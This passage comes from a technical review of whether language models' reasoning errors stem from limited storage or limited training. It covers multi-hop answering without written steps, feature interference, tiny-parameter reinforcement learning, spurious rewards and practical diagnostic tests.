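Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding simple two-hop examples to the training text well before the trillionth token. The recommendation is reasonable, but the study does not include a large model trained that way. The improvement at 8 billion weights suggests that size also matters, although the largest models had more layers and greater width as well as more storage. A larger network may need fewer examples to learn to combine facts.

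### Current models without written steps

The strongest models now do much better than this. In January 2026, Greenblatt published *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, which tests models on real facts such as award winners, atomic numbers and the ages at which famous people died. One question is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt chose questions that a model was unlikely to have memorised, and for which always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

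GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. Two newer models did much better, especially when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers are called filler tokens because they contain no information about the answer.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
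| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain, because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. This unusual set-up could have lowered the scores, and there is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected and raised them. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

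Filler tokens help narrow down the cause of the errors. They give the network more positions at which to compute but add no weights. They also don't lengthen the chain of layers, because information at every position still moves only from earlier layers to later ones. When filler turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model must already have had the facts and enough layers to combine them. The extra positions may let it attempt the same lookup several times in parallel or finish the first hop sooner.

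The effect extends beyond two-hop questions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on arithmetic problems from 45.8% to 57.0%.

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables listing every fact a question might need. With the question and the tables repeated in the prompt, the model answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Yet it had done worse than Opus 4 when it had to recall the facts from its weights. Opus 4.5 evidently had enough layers for at least three lookups in a row, although matching words in a prompt may take fewer layers than recalling a fact.

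Recalling the facts was part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt used only facts that seemed better known, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%. A model is least likely to have stored obscure facts and has had the least practice using them, so this result fits both the storage view and the training view. Gemini 3 Pro's score, however, fell from 60% to 53% on the same questions, for unclear reasons.

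Models were also better at adding up several recalled facts than at chaining the same number of them. A model can look up the facts for a sum in parallel, but each lookup in a chain needs the result of the one before.

By September 2026, an OpenAI model could follow much longer chains. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.5 on 37 tests without written reasoning. On the n-hop lookup test, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%, including at ten hops. On competition mathematics, the score rose from 39% to 77%, and 500 filler tokens added another 12 points. Astra's instructions differed from those given to the earlier models and told it to answer at once without planning or checking, but it used no reasoning tokens.

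Astra may owe part of this improvement to looping. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's design reuses layers, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited this reuse. Greater size or better training could also have produced the gain, and the comparison with GPT-5.5 cannot separate these causes. It does show that language models need not fail on long chains when they answer without written steps. Astra still scored only 15% on KenKen, a number puzzle, and 31% on sudoku, so success at chained lookups does not carry over to every problem that takes many steps.

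## Whether interference predicts real errors

Overlap between features affects reasoning scores only if it causes mistakes in trained language models. Toy networks and noise formulas show how it could, but a real model might limit overlap between features it uses together, or correct the resulting errors. Researchers can test this with two-hop questions by selecting ones whose parts a model answers correctly, then checking whether feature overlap between the parts predicts which full questions it gets wrong.

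### Measuring overlap between concepts

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, ran such a test. They accept that an ideal decoder could recover overlapping features without loss. But they argue that activations are noisy and that later layers decode them imperfectly, so a network easily confuses features that point in similar directions. For a combination of n directions a₁ to aₙ, their interference score is

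I = max over i of (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|

The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Two directions 60° apart have a cosine of 0.5 and a score of 0.25. If a combination also includes a third direction at right angles to both, the score falls to 0.17. Lu and colleagues estimate each concept's direction from examples of that concept alone, so they can calculate the score without running the model on the combination.

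Lu and colleagues began with SCAN, an artificial language in which commands such as "jump twice" translate into sequences of actions. A network that has learned "run twice" and "jump" should be able to carry out "jump twice" even if it has never seen that command. They trained ten-layer transformers of four widths on 4% to 80% of the distinct commands, and kept the total number of training examples at 100,000. The table shows accuracy on the test commands.

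| Share of commands in training | Width 8 | Width 12 | Width 32 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16.9% | 70.3% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 8% | 46.8% | 96.3% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 16% | 76.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| 32% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| 80% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Nearly every network that made enough errors to analyse was wrong more often on commands with higher interference scores. The strongest correlation between the score and correctness on individual commands was −0.28, at width 12 and 4% coverage. The pattern generally held among commands that combined the same number of words, so command length does not explain it. In 11 of 13 settings, correctness was also more closely related to the score than to the words' frequency in training or how often they occurred together.

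### Too little width or too little variety

The table suggests that these errors don't come from a lack of capacity. With the same number of training examples, the network of width 8 scored 16.9% when those examples covered 4% of the commands and 95.0% when they covered 32%, so even the narrowest network had enough capacity for nearly everything the test required. Width still mattered at 4% coverage, where increasing it from 8 to 12 raised the score by 53 points. A narrow network therefore seems to need more varied examples to find a solution that works.

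Training coverage also changed the directions. Networks that saw few distinct commands gave similar directions to words with similar roles, such as "jump" and "walk". With more coverage, the directions spread out more evenly. SCAN commands use only 13 words, so a network of width 32 or 64 could place all of them at right angles, although it also needs directions for other things, such as its position in the output. At those widths, the overlap probably comes from the training data rather than a shortage of dimensions. Interference may therefore cause errors even in a network wide enough to keep the words' directions from overlapping.

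Another experiment raises doubts about whether overlap causes the errors. Lu and colleagues compared 75 networks of width 32, trained on the same 32% of commands from different random starting points. If a network's own overlaps caused its errors, its own scores should predict them better than another network's scores. Its own scores were only slightly better, ranking 42nd out of 75 on average, counting from the worst, where chance would give 38th. Another network's scores therefore did better about 44% of the time. Most of the predictive power seems to come from something the networks share, such as which words the task makes similar. But these networks got about 98.5% of commands right, which left few errors to predict.

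### Two-hop questions in language models

Lu and colleagues then tested Llama-3.2-3B, OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on two-hop questions from 26 datasets. For example, "When was the author of *1984* born?" combines "Who wrote *1984*?" with "When was George Orwell born?" They kept only questions for which the model answered both parts correctly, and used the activations at the last token of each part as that part's direction. For two directions, the interference score is half the absolute value of the cosine between them.

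They sorted the questions by score and divided them into bins. For Llama, the correlation between interference and accuracy across the bins was −0.855. (An appendix gives 0.885, with the order of the bins reversed.) For individual questions, the correlation was only −0.21, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in correctness. Averaging over many questions cancels out most of the other causes of error, so the correlation across bins can be strong even if interference has only a small effect on each answer.

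| Model | Correlation across bins | Correlation for single questions | Share of questions wrong | Average precision in finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.855 | −0.210 | 78.4% | 87.3% |
| OLMo-7B | −0.902 | −0.146 | 78.6% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.914 | −0.207 | 60.3% | 69.9% |

The last column shows how well the score ranks wrong answers ahead of right ones. A random order would give a figure about equal to the share of questions answered wrong, so the score improves on chance by 5 to 10 points. This could help developers decide which questions to test first, but the score leaves most errors unexplained.

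The result also depends on a correction. Activations cluster by type of question, and Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring the angles. Without this step, the correlation for single questions in Llama was +0.178, so more overlap went with more correct answers. The correction is reasonable, because the expected pattern appeared within individual pairs of clusters even without it. Still, other researchers need to replicate the finding, because its sign changes with the grouping of questions.

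A separate experiment tested facts in ten languages other than English, treating each question as a combination of a fact, measured in English, and a language. For Qwen, the score ranked errors better than chance in nine languages but not in Chinese. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, recalls some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining a fact with a language, but the experiment does not show whether this is true.

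These results do not establish a capacity limit in the language models. The three models differ in training data, layers and width, and Lu and colleagues did not train versions that differed only in width. They could control for word frequency in SCAN, but not for how often the facts in the two-hop questions appeared in the models' training text. Two questions may also have similar activations because they concern the same subject, and that subject may be difficult for other reasons. A model that stores the second fact only in its early layers would fail regardless of the angle between the two parts.

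### Whether models correct the errors

Hänni and colleagues' designs for computing with overlapping features need layers that correct errors along the way. If trained models also correct errors, their features could overlap heavily without much harm to reasoning. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for signs of this.

A network that corrects errors should ignore small random disturbances but respond to real features. The researchers rotated the activations for short texts at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction, then measured how much the activations near the end of the network changed. Small rotations had almost no effect, while larger ones had a strong one. They then compared rotations towards one candidate feature with rotations towards a mixture of two.

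They obtained their main candidates by contrasting prompts. For gender, they averaged the differences between the activations for pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Suppose x is the size of the push along one candidate, as a fraction of the push that produces a fixed effect on its own, and y is the same for the other candidate. The mixtures that produce the same effect fit the curve

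xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, an even mixture needs the same total push as a single candidate, so the model doesn't favour single candidates over the mixture. If p is larger, the mixture needs a bigger push, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is about 1.05 when p is 2.3 and approaches 1.41 as p grows. The threshold is 2 because a network with p = 2 can favour at most as many directions as it has dimensions, which is too few if features outnumber dimensions.

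| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Median p |
|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.30 |
| Features found by a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect | 2.16 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Differences between random pairs of texts | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variation | 1.97 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The last three rows are controls. The directions from contrasting prompts also gave values of about 2.3 in five other models, and the median stayed between 2.11 and 2.50 when the researchers varied the layer, the text and the measure of effect.

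The true value of p may be higher, because the candidates probably match the model's features only roughly. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the exact directions, but 2.3 to 2.6 along directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them.

If a model can correct interference, it would remove most of the noise before it affected an answer, which would weaken the claim that interference harms reasoning. The evidence that models do this is still indirect. A mixture needed only about 5% more push than a single candidate, and the experiment did not measure whether the model answered questions correctly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also note that a model might resist disturbances by pulling unusual activations back towards familiar ones, without treating features as fixed directions.

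Correction is also compatible with the errors that Lu and colleagues predicted. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only pairs of contrasting-prompt directions with a cosine below 0.1, but the interference score predicts the most errors where the cosine is high. A model could remove faint noise from many unrelated features and still confuse two closely aligned features that it must use together to answer a question.

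### More neurons with the same number of weights

A correlation between overlap and errors cannot show which causes which, so researchers have to change the overlap and test whether accuracy also changes. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) did this in small networks by spreading the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons.

Kong and colleagues trained a network on 32 true-or-false inputs in eight groups of four to report whether all four inputs were true in at least one group. With eight neurons, it was right 78.7% of the time. They then split each neuron into two, divided its input connections equally between them, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 88.7% when they divided the connections at random, and to 99.4% when they kept each group of inputs together. Only the grouped split builds part of the answer into the network. Overlap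 between the features also fell, and across network sizes it fell most where accuracy improved most.

This is good evidence that crowding can lower accuracy on a logical task, and a shortage of weights does not explain the loss. The benefit shrank as the original network became wider and grew when the network had more to represent, as expected if capacity were the limit. The method also improved image classifiers, and on one set of pictures an expanded network matched ordinary networks with at least 1.2 times as many weights. Kong and colleagues leave transformers to future work, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to language models, whose layers have thousands of dimensions.

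### Training features to overlap less

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) reduced overlap in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 26 layers. They placed a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features after the thirteenth layer, so that all information had to pass through it. While training the autoencoder on mathematical problems, they added a penalty on the squared overlaps between its features. They then froze the feature directions and adjusted the language model around them with LoRA.

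The features became easier to change one at a time. In 3,960 tests, the researchers swapped the feature for one first name with the feature for another while the model solved a word problem. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one. In one example outside these tests, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman but still reached the correct total of 624 pages.

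Accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, did not change significantly. If overlap had been causing errors on these problems, reducing it by a large amount should have raised the score. However, the penalty applied at only one layer, and the autoencoder allowed only 20 features to be active at once, which may already have kept interference low. The model could also write out its working, and its training problems included variations on GSM8K's training set. Miller and colleagues did not test two-hop questions without written steps, where interference should cause more errors.

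### Robustness and superposition

Adversarial training may be another way to change overlap. It adds adversarial examples to the training data, which are inputs with tiny alterations that cause a network to make mistakes. These alterations could work by disturbing many features that overlap with the one under attack. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. If overlap causes this vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce overlap.

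Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, confirmed both parts of this in toy networks with 100 features and a width of 20. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In ResNet18, an image classifier, adversarial training made the activations easier for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis interpreted this as a sign of less superposition, but they had no way to change superposition directly in a real model.

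Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that the effect can go either way. They measure how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

and superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. Four equally active features on two neurons give a value of 2. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6 and the value is 1.3. Any value above 1 means that the layer represents more than its neurons could hold without interference.

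Adversarial training increased the effective number of features by up to a factor of two when networks had to distinguish two classes of image, but cut it by as much as 60% when there were ten classes. Narrow networks tended to lose features, while wide ones tended to gain them. A network with spare capacity can therefore become more robust while its superposition increases, which contradicts the simple version of the theory.

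Superposition may fall just because the network is representing less. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that small alterations could wipe out. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features. A language model that lost features this way might reason worse despite less interference.

Bereska and colleagues also studied small transformers that sort or reverse short sequences, which are closer to reasoning tasks. The networks used about 10 effective features for sorting and 12 for reversal. When the researchers gave them fewer dimensions than features, performance got worse and then collapsed, but superposition never rose above 1. They suggest that overlap doesn't help here because these tasks need most of the features on every input. If other reasoning procedures work this way, a network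 that is too narrow would fail without showing much superposition, and researchers looking for interference would miss the capacity limit.

The studies of adversarial training did not measure reasoning in language models, and GSM8K scores barely moved when Miller and colleagues reduced overlap. A better test would reduce overlap between the concepts that a question combines. Researchers could use the score of Lu and colleagues to choose two-hop questions with high interference, then train two copies of a model on the same text for the same number of steps. Training would penalize overlap between the chosen concepts in one copy and apply an equal penalty to unrelated pairs in the other. If the first copy made fewer errors on the chosen questions than the second, interference must have caused some of the second copy's errors. Repeating the experiment at several widths would show whether wider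 models gain less, as they should if the overlap comes from a lack of room.

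## How small a change can raise a reasoning score

An update of N bits can add at most N bits of information to a model. If an update of a few hundred bits raises a reasoning score by ten points, the model's weights must already have held most of the facts and rules needed for the higher score. Researchers have now tried updates small enough to make this argument precise.

### Thirteen trained numbers

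LoRA, the most common adapter, freezes a table of weights W and adds the product of two thin trainable tables. Even the thinnest version has about 3 million trainable numbers on Llama 3 8B. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much smaller with a method called TinyLoRA. They split W into patterns, each of which links a direction in the input to a direction in the output, and keep only the strongest two. The update recombines those patterns:

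W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the patterns and their strengths, and the small tables P₁ to P_u are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u. The model's weight tables can share these numbers, so the whole update can depend on a single trained number.

Reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion weights, from 76% to 91% with only 13 trained numbers. With 120, the score reached 95%. During training, the model attempted each GSM8K problem four times, and a program rewarded the answers that matched the key. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is enough to record the attributes of four of the invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

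The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain. For a comparison on several tests, Morris and colleagues took the untrained model's scores from other researchers, who reported 88.2% on GSM8K. With 13 trained numbers, the model scored less than 4 points above that baseline. The other baselines in the comparison came from the same researchers, but the gains on harder tests are larger.

| Numbers trained | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
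|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 78.0% | 16.7% | 60.0% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight, and training 196 achieved 87%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

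All of these tests are mathematical. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) also covered programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. They first trained an ordinary LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it and rounded the result. The small version kept 84% to 97% of the performance, although its update was on average 14,796 times more compressible.

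### Bits in a reward and bits in a worked solution

Supervised training, in which a model learns to predict worked solutions token by token, did much worse than reinforcement learning with such small updates. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues found that it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

They explain the gap by how much information the model has to absorb under each method. Suppose a worked solution has 150 tokens, and the model needs half a bit on average to predict each one. The goal of supervised training is to remove all 75 bits of error, including those that come from the writer's choice of words and layout. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, and the only new information is whether each one was right. Four graded attempts therefore provide at most four bits.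 If the model is right 90% of the time, the rewards are mostly predictable and provide only about 1.9 bits.

Three passes through the 7,500 problems in GSM8K could still provide up to 90,000 bits, far more than 208, but much of that information is redundant. Training repeatedly rewards whatever tends to accompany correct answers, while the effects of accidental details cancel out. Supervised training doesn't distinguish the details that matter in this way, so the model has to fit them all.

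### How much an adapter can hold

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the capacity of adapters with the random-data method used for full models. On a model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 when the whole model was trained. The lowest-rank adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained weight, and those figures were still rising when training stopped. Among adapters of nearly equal size on the small model, those in the layers that process each token separately stored 1.5 times as much as those in the attention layers.

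Nobody has measured the capacity of an adapter with 13 trained numbers. If each number held 2.0 to 3.4 bits, the adapter would hold 26 to 44 bits, which is less than it takes to store the attributes of a single invented person.

Ordinary adapters are much larger than their tasks require. Tan and colleagues trained adapters with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 three-digit additions, by either supervised training or reinforcement learning. At 2 bits per weight, each adapter could hold about 4.4 million bits. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. To measure how much each adapter had stored about particular examples, the researchers compared how well it predicted answers to the training problems and to similar unseen ones. After correcting for differences between the two sets, they found that the adapter stored about 193 bits with supervised training and about 57 with reinforcement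 learning. These figures exclude the general skill of addition, which improves predictions on both sets equally.

They also put random two-digit codes in the training data for another task. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the codes, and reinforcement learning stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the training set, the model produced it at most 10 times in 1,536 attempts, so it had few correct guesses to learn from. Reinforcement learning can store an answer that the model already produces often, but it is a poor way to add an arbitrary fact.

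### A model that rarely finished its reasoning

Qwen3.5-0.8B has 873 million weights and can write out a chain of thought before it answers. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) gave it up to 4,096 tokens for each problem in MATH-500. The model usually repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, finished its reasoning on one or two of the 500 problems, and scored 15.4%. Someone who saw only that score might conclude the model was too small for the mathematics.

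Syed collected 7,111 correct answers that the model wrote with its thinking mode off, and reformatted them as finished chains of thought. Syed then froze all the weights except those whose adjustment would most improve the model's prediction of these answers.

| Change to the model | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| 140 chosen weights | 39.0% |
| 1,398 chosen weights | 42.9% |
| 139,750 chosen weights | 45.5% |
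| 1,398 random weights | 16.3% |
| 139,750 random weights | 43.4% |
| None, thinking mode off | 41.0% |

The choice of weights determined the result of the smaller update but hardly affected the larger one. Fifty training examples were enough for a similar gain. Although the training was supervised, 140 weights were enough, perhaps because the model had written the examples itself and had little new wording to learn. The gap that Morris and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on who wrote the solutions.

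Most of the 1,398 chosen weights multiply one of four activations that hardly vary from token to token. If an activation is always close to 2.2, adding 0.1 to a weight that multiplies it adds about 0.22 to the result, whatever the input. Many networks have separate trainable constants, called biases, for this purpose, but the linear layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B have none.

To test this explanation, Syed trained only the weights attached to those four activations and calculated the constant vector that the change added in each of the first three layers. Adding these three vectors to the unedited model raised its score on 96 problems from 11.5% to 45.8%. The edit itself scored 42.7%, although the model finished somewhat more answers with the edit than with the vectors. The vectors changed the course of the model's reasoning so that it finished more answers than before. They cannot contain the steps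 for solving any of the problems, because each vector is the same for every problem.

Other researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the same model's weights and edit them. Astra changed 131,072 weights, and the reported score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% with a limit of 32,768 tokens. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an edit that changed only 1,023 values in a single column. Syed says this edit raised the score by 29 points.

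Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, asked whether Astra's edit had added any ability. In their own runs, the edit raised the score from 7.6% to 51.7%. Switching off the thinking mode without changing the weights raised it from 7.6% to 48.6%, a gain 93% as large.

Yang and colleagues then gave the unedited model 32 attempts at each of the 426 problems on which it had always run out of tokens, using eight ways of stopping the repetition, such as ending its reasoning early. It solved the problems that account for 97.7% of the edited model's correct answers. They gave each version 32 new attempts at the 101 problems the unedited model had not solved. The edited model solved 36, and the unedited model with thinking off solved 55.

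The test can miss real additions. The researchers also trained a copy of the model on solutions from a larger model, which should have taught it something new. The test detected the improvement on GSM8K but not on MATH-500. Syed later combined Astra's edit with a half-strength version of the 139,750-weight edit and reached 62.2%, well above either edit alone. Nobody has checked whether the combined edit solves problems that the unedited model never solves.

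### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers have debated whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or only elicits ability the model already has. A score based on one attempt per problem cannot settle the question. Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and the trained model solves it in 80%. Judging by one attempt from each, training seems to have taught the solution. But given 256 independent attempts, the base model would have a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once.

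Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how many problems base and trained models solved when given different numbers of attempts. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

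Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Answers on AIME, one of the benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A base model's attempts vary more, so it has more chances to guess correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass every test.

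Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, gave a different result. A distilled model with 7 billion weights solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts both were given. A network of that size therefore had room for procedures that the base model lacked.

The replies concern how researchers train and grade the models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve. It also cites studies that reached more favourable conclusions by grading the reasoning as well as the answer. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would eventually let the trained model overtake the base model.

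Cai and colleagues also explain why ordinary reinforcement learning can stall. GRPO, the algorithm in most of these experiments, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation + a small constant)

If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. That is a likely reason LittleLearner did not learn the mathematics missing from its training text through rewards alone.

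To get past this obstacle, Cai and colleagues added a small amount of teaching to reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, the model was given a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of what it could solve, then trained with reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This supports Yue and colleagues on the ordinary method, since the models could solve more problems after receiving solutions from outside. The number of weights did not change, so limited capacity had not been what kept the models from solving the additional problems.

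### Rewards that carry no information

Reinforcement learning can raise a score even when the rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. The random rewards contained no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the gain was already in the model or the prompts.

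Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. They argue that clipping favours habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code, and it is more accurate when it does. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to more than 90% under uninformative rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that a meaningless prompt also improved the MATH-500 score, by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

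A low baseline can make such gains look larger than they are. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model's score with a few worked examples in its prompt, since these are easy to add.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that test questions had leaked into Qwen's training text. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked, only correct rewards produced stable gains. If leaked answers explain the improvement, the small updates to Qwen models may partly have brought out memorised solutions instead of a procedure. In the TinyLoRA experiments, Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for similar results, which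 is consistent with this explanation.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It argues that clipping has too small an effect, and it reports gains in other models. It also suggests that stronger models suffer less from random rewards because fewer of their wrong answers get rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

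Later experiments show that leaked questions cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic problems to train two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on the same sets of answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining and the other from shortly after the developers had switched to more specialised text. When both learned from the earlier checkpoint's answers, the best of 16 runs raised the later checkpoint's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the earlier one never exceeded 9.5%. The average gains were only 4.5 and 0.6 points, so random rewards are unreliable even where they can help.

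Mao and colleagues also found two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. Two models with equal scores can therefore differ greatly in how close they are to solving the problems. The OLMo-2 checkpoints responded better to rewards as pretraining went on, and because they are all the same size, that improvement came from what the weights had learned.

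### How much room the procedure takes

An update of 26 bytes can activate a procedure that pretraining has already stored in the base model's weights, whether that procedure takes up a thousand bits or a billion. The size of the update therefore can't be used to estimate the size of the procedure.

They also provide little information about the problems that a model still gets wrong. Even after all of its weights were trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct missed about 22% of MATH-500 and 80% of AIME 2024. Those problems may require facts or methods that it never stored.

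A defender of the storage view could point out that larger models need smaller updates. Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained values to reach 95% of the best score. Smaller models may have had no room to store the procedure in a form that a few trained values could activate. But they may also have learned it less well from the same text, and the size of the update can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

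## How to tell a storage limit from a training limit

A small update cannot show why a model still gets other problems wrong. An evaluator can narrow down the cause with six tests. The first two need only new prompts, the next two need small training runs, and the last two require training new models, so it makes sense to run them in that order and stop once the cause is clear.

### From new prompts to small training runs

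The easiest test is to put every fact a question needs into the prompt. If the score rises, the model was failing to recall facts. If the score stays the same, the model probably lacks a rule or enough computing steps, or the test requires something extra. Added facts also give the model more items to distinguish, so a fair comparison requires padding the original prompt with irrelevant facts of the same length.

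The second test lets the model write out its reasoning, answer in any format and use as many tokens as it needs. A short output limit can by itself produce a score of zero. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a way of adding facts to a compressed model and taught it 99 winning lottery draws. The model recalled all 99 when it had enough tokens to answer. Earlier, they had limited answers to 16 tokens, although some needed 25. The model had then seemed to recall none of the draws, and they were ready to report that arbitrary facts are harder to learn.

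If a network does better when it writes out its steps, that is usually a sign that it had too few computing steps to answer directly. The gain can also come from limited storage, because a network that answers two-hop questions directly may need to store a second copy of its facts.

The third test trains a minimal adapter on a few hundred similar problems. If an update as small as TinyLoRA's brings a large gain, the model already had most of what the problems require. A gain from a larger adapter is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning can teach new material as well as elicit what the model already has. To guard against this, the evaluator can choose training problems that involve none of the facts or rules in the test problems.

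If the adapter doesn't help, the evaluator may have trained it poorly. Liu and colleagues first trained a LoRA adapter on Mistral-7B with settings that had worked on a smaller model, and this ruined the adapted model. When they cut the learning rate to a quarter, the adapted model recalled 34% of the new facts.

The fourth test estimates whether the task could fit in the weights. The evaluator measures the design's storage ceiling by training on random answers, then divides the bits the task requires by this ceiling to get the capacity fraction that Song and Ye used. Nobody knows how many bits a network needs for a given rule, but the number needed to memorise every answer can serve as an upper limit.

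The estimated share of a network's capacity that a task uses is more reliable when it is low. A better-trained network might store more than the measured ceiling, so a task that takes up 10% of that ceiling uses no more than 10% of the true capacity. A share of 95% may only mean that poor training settings made the measured ceiling too low. The calculation also has to include everything else the network must store, which is feasible for a small network trained on known data but not for a model trained on web text.

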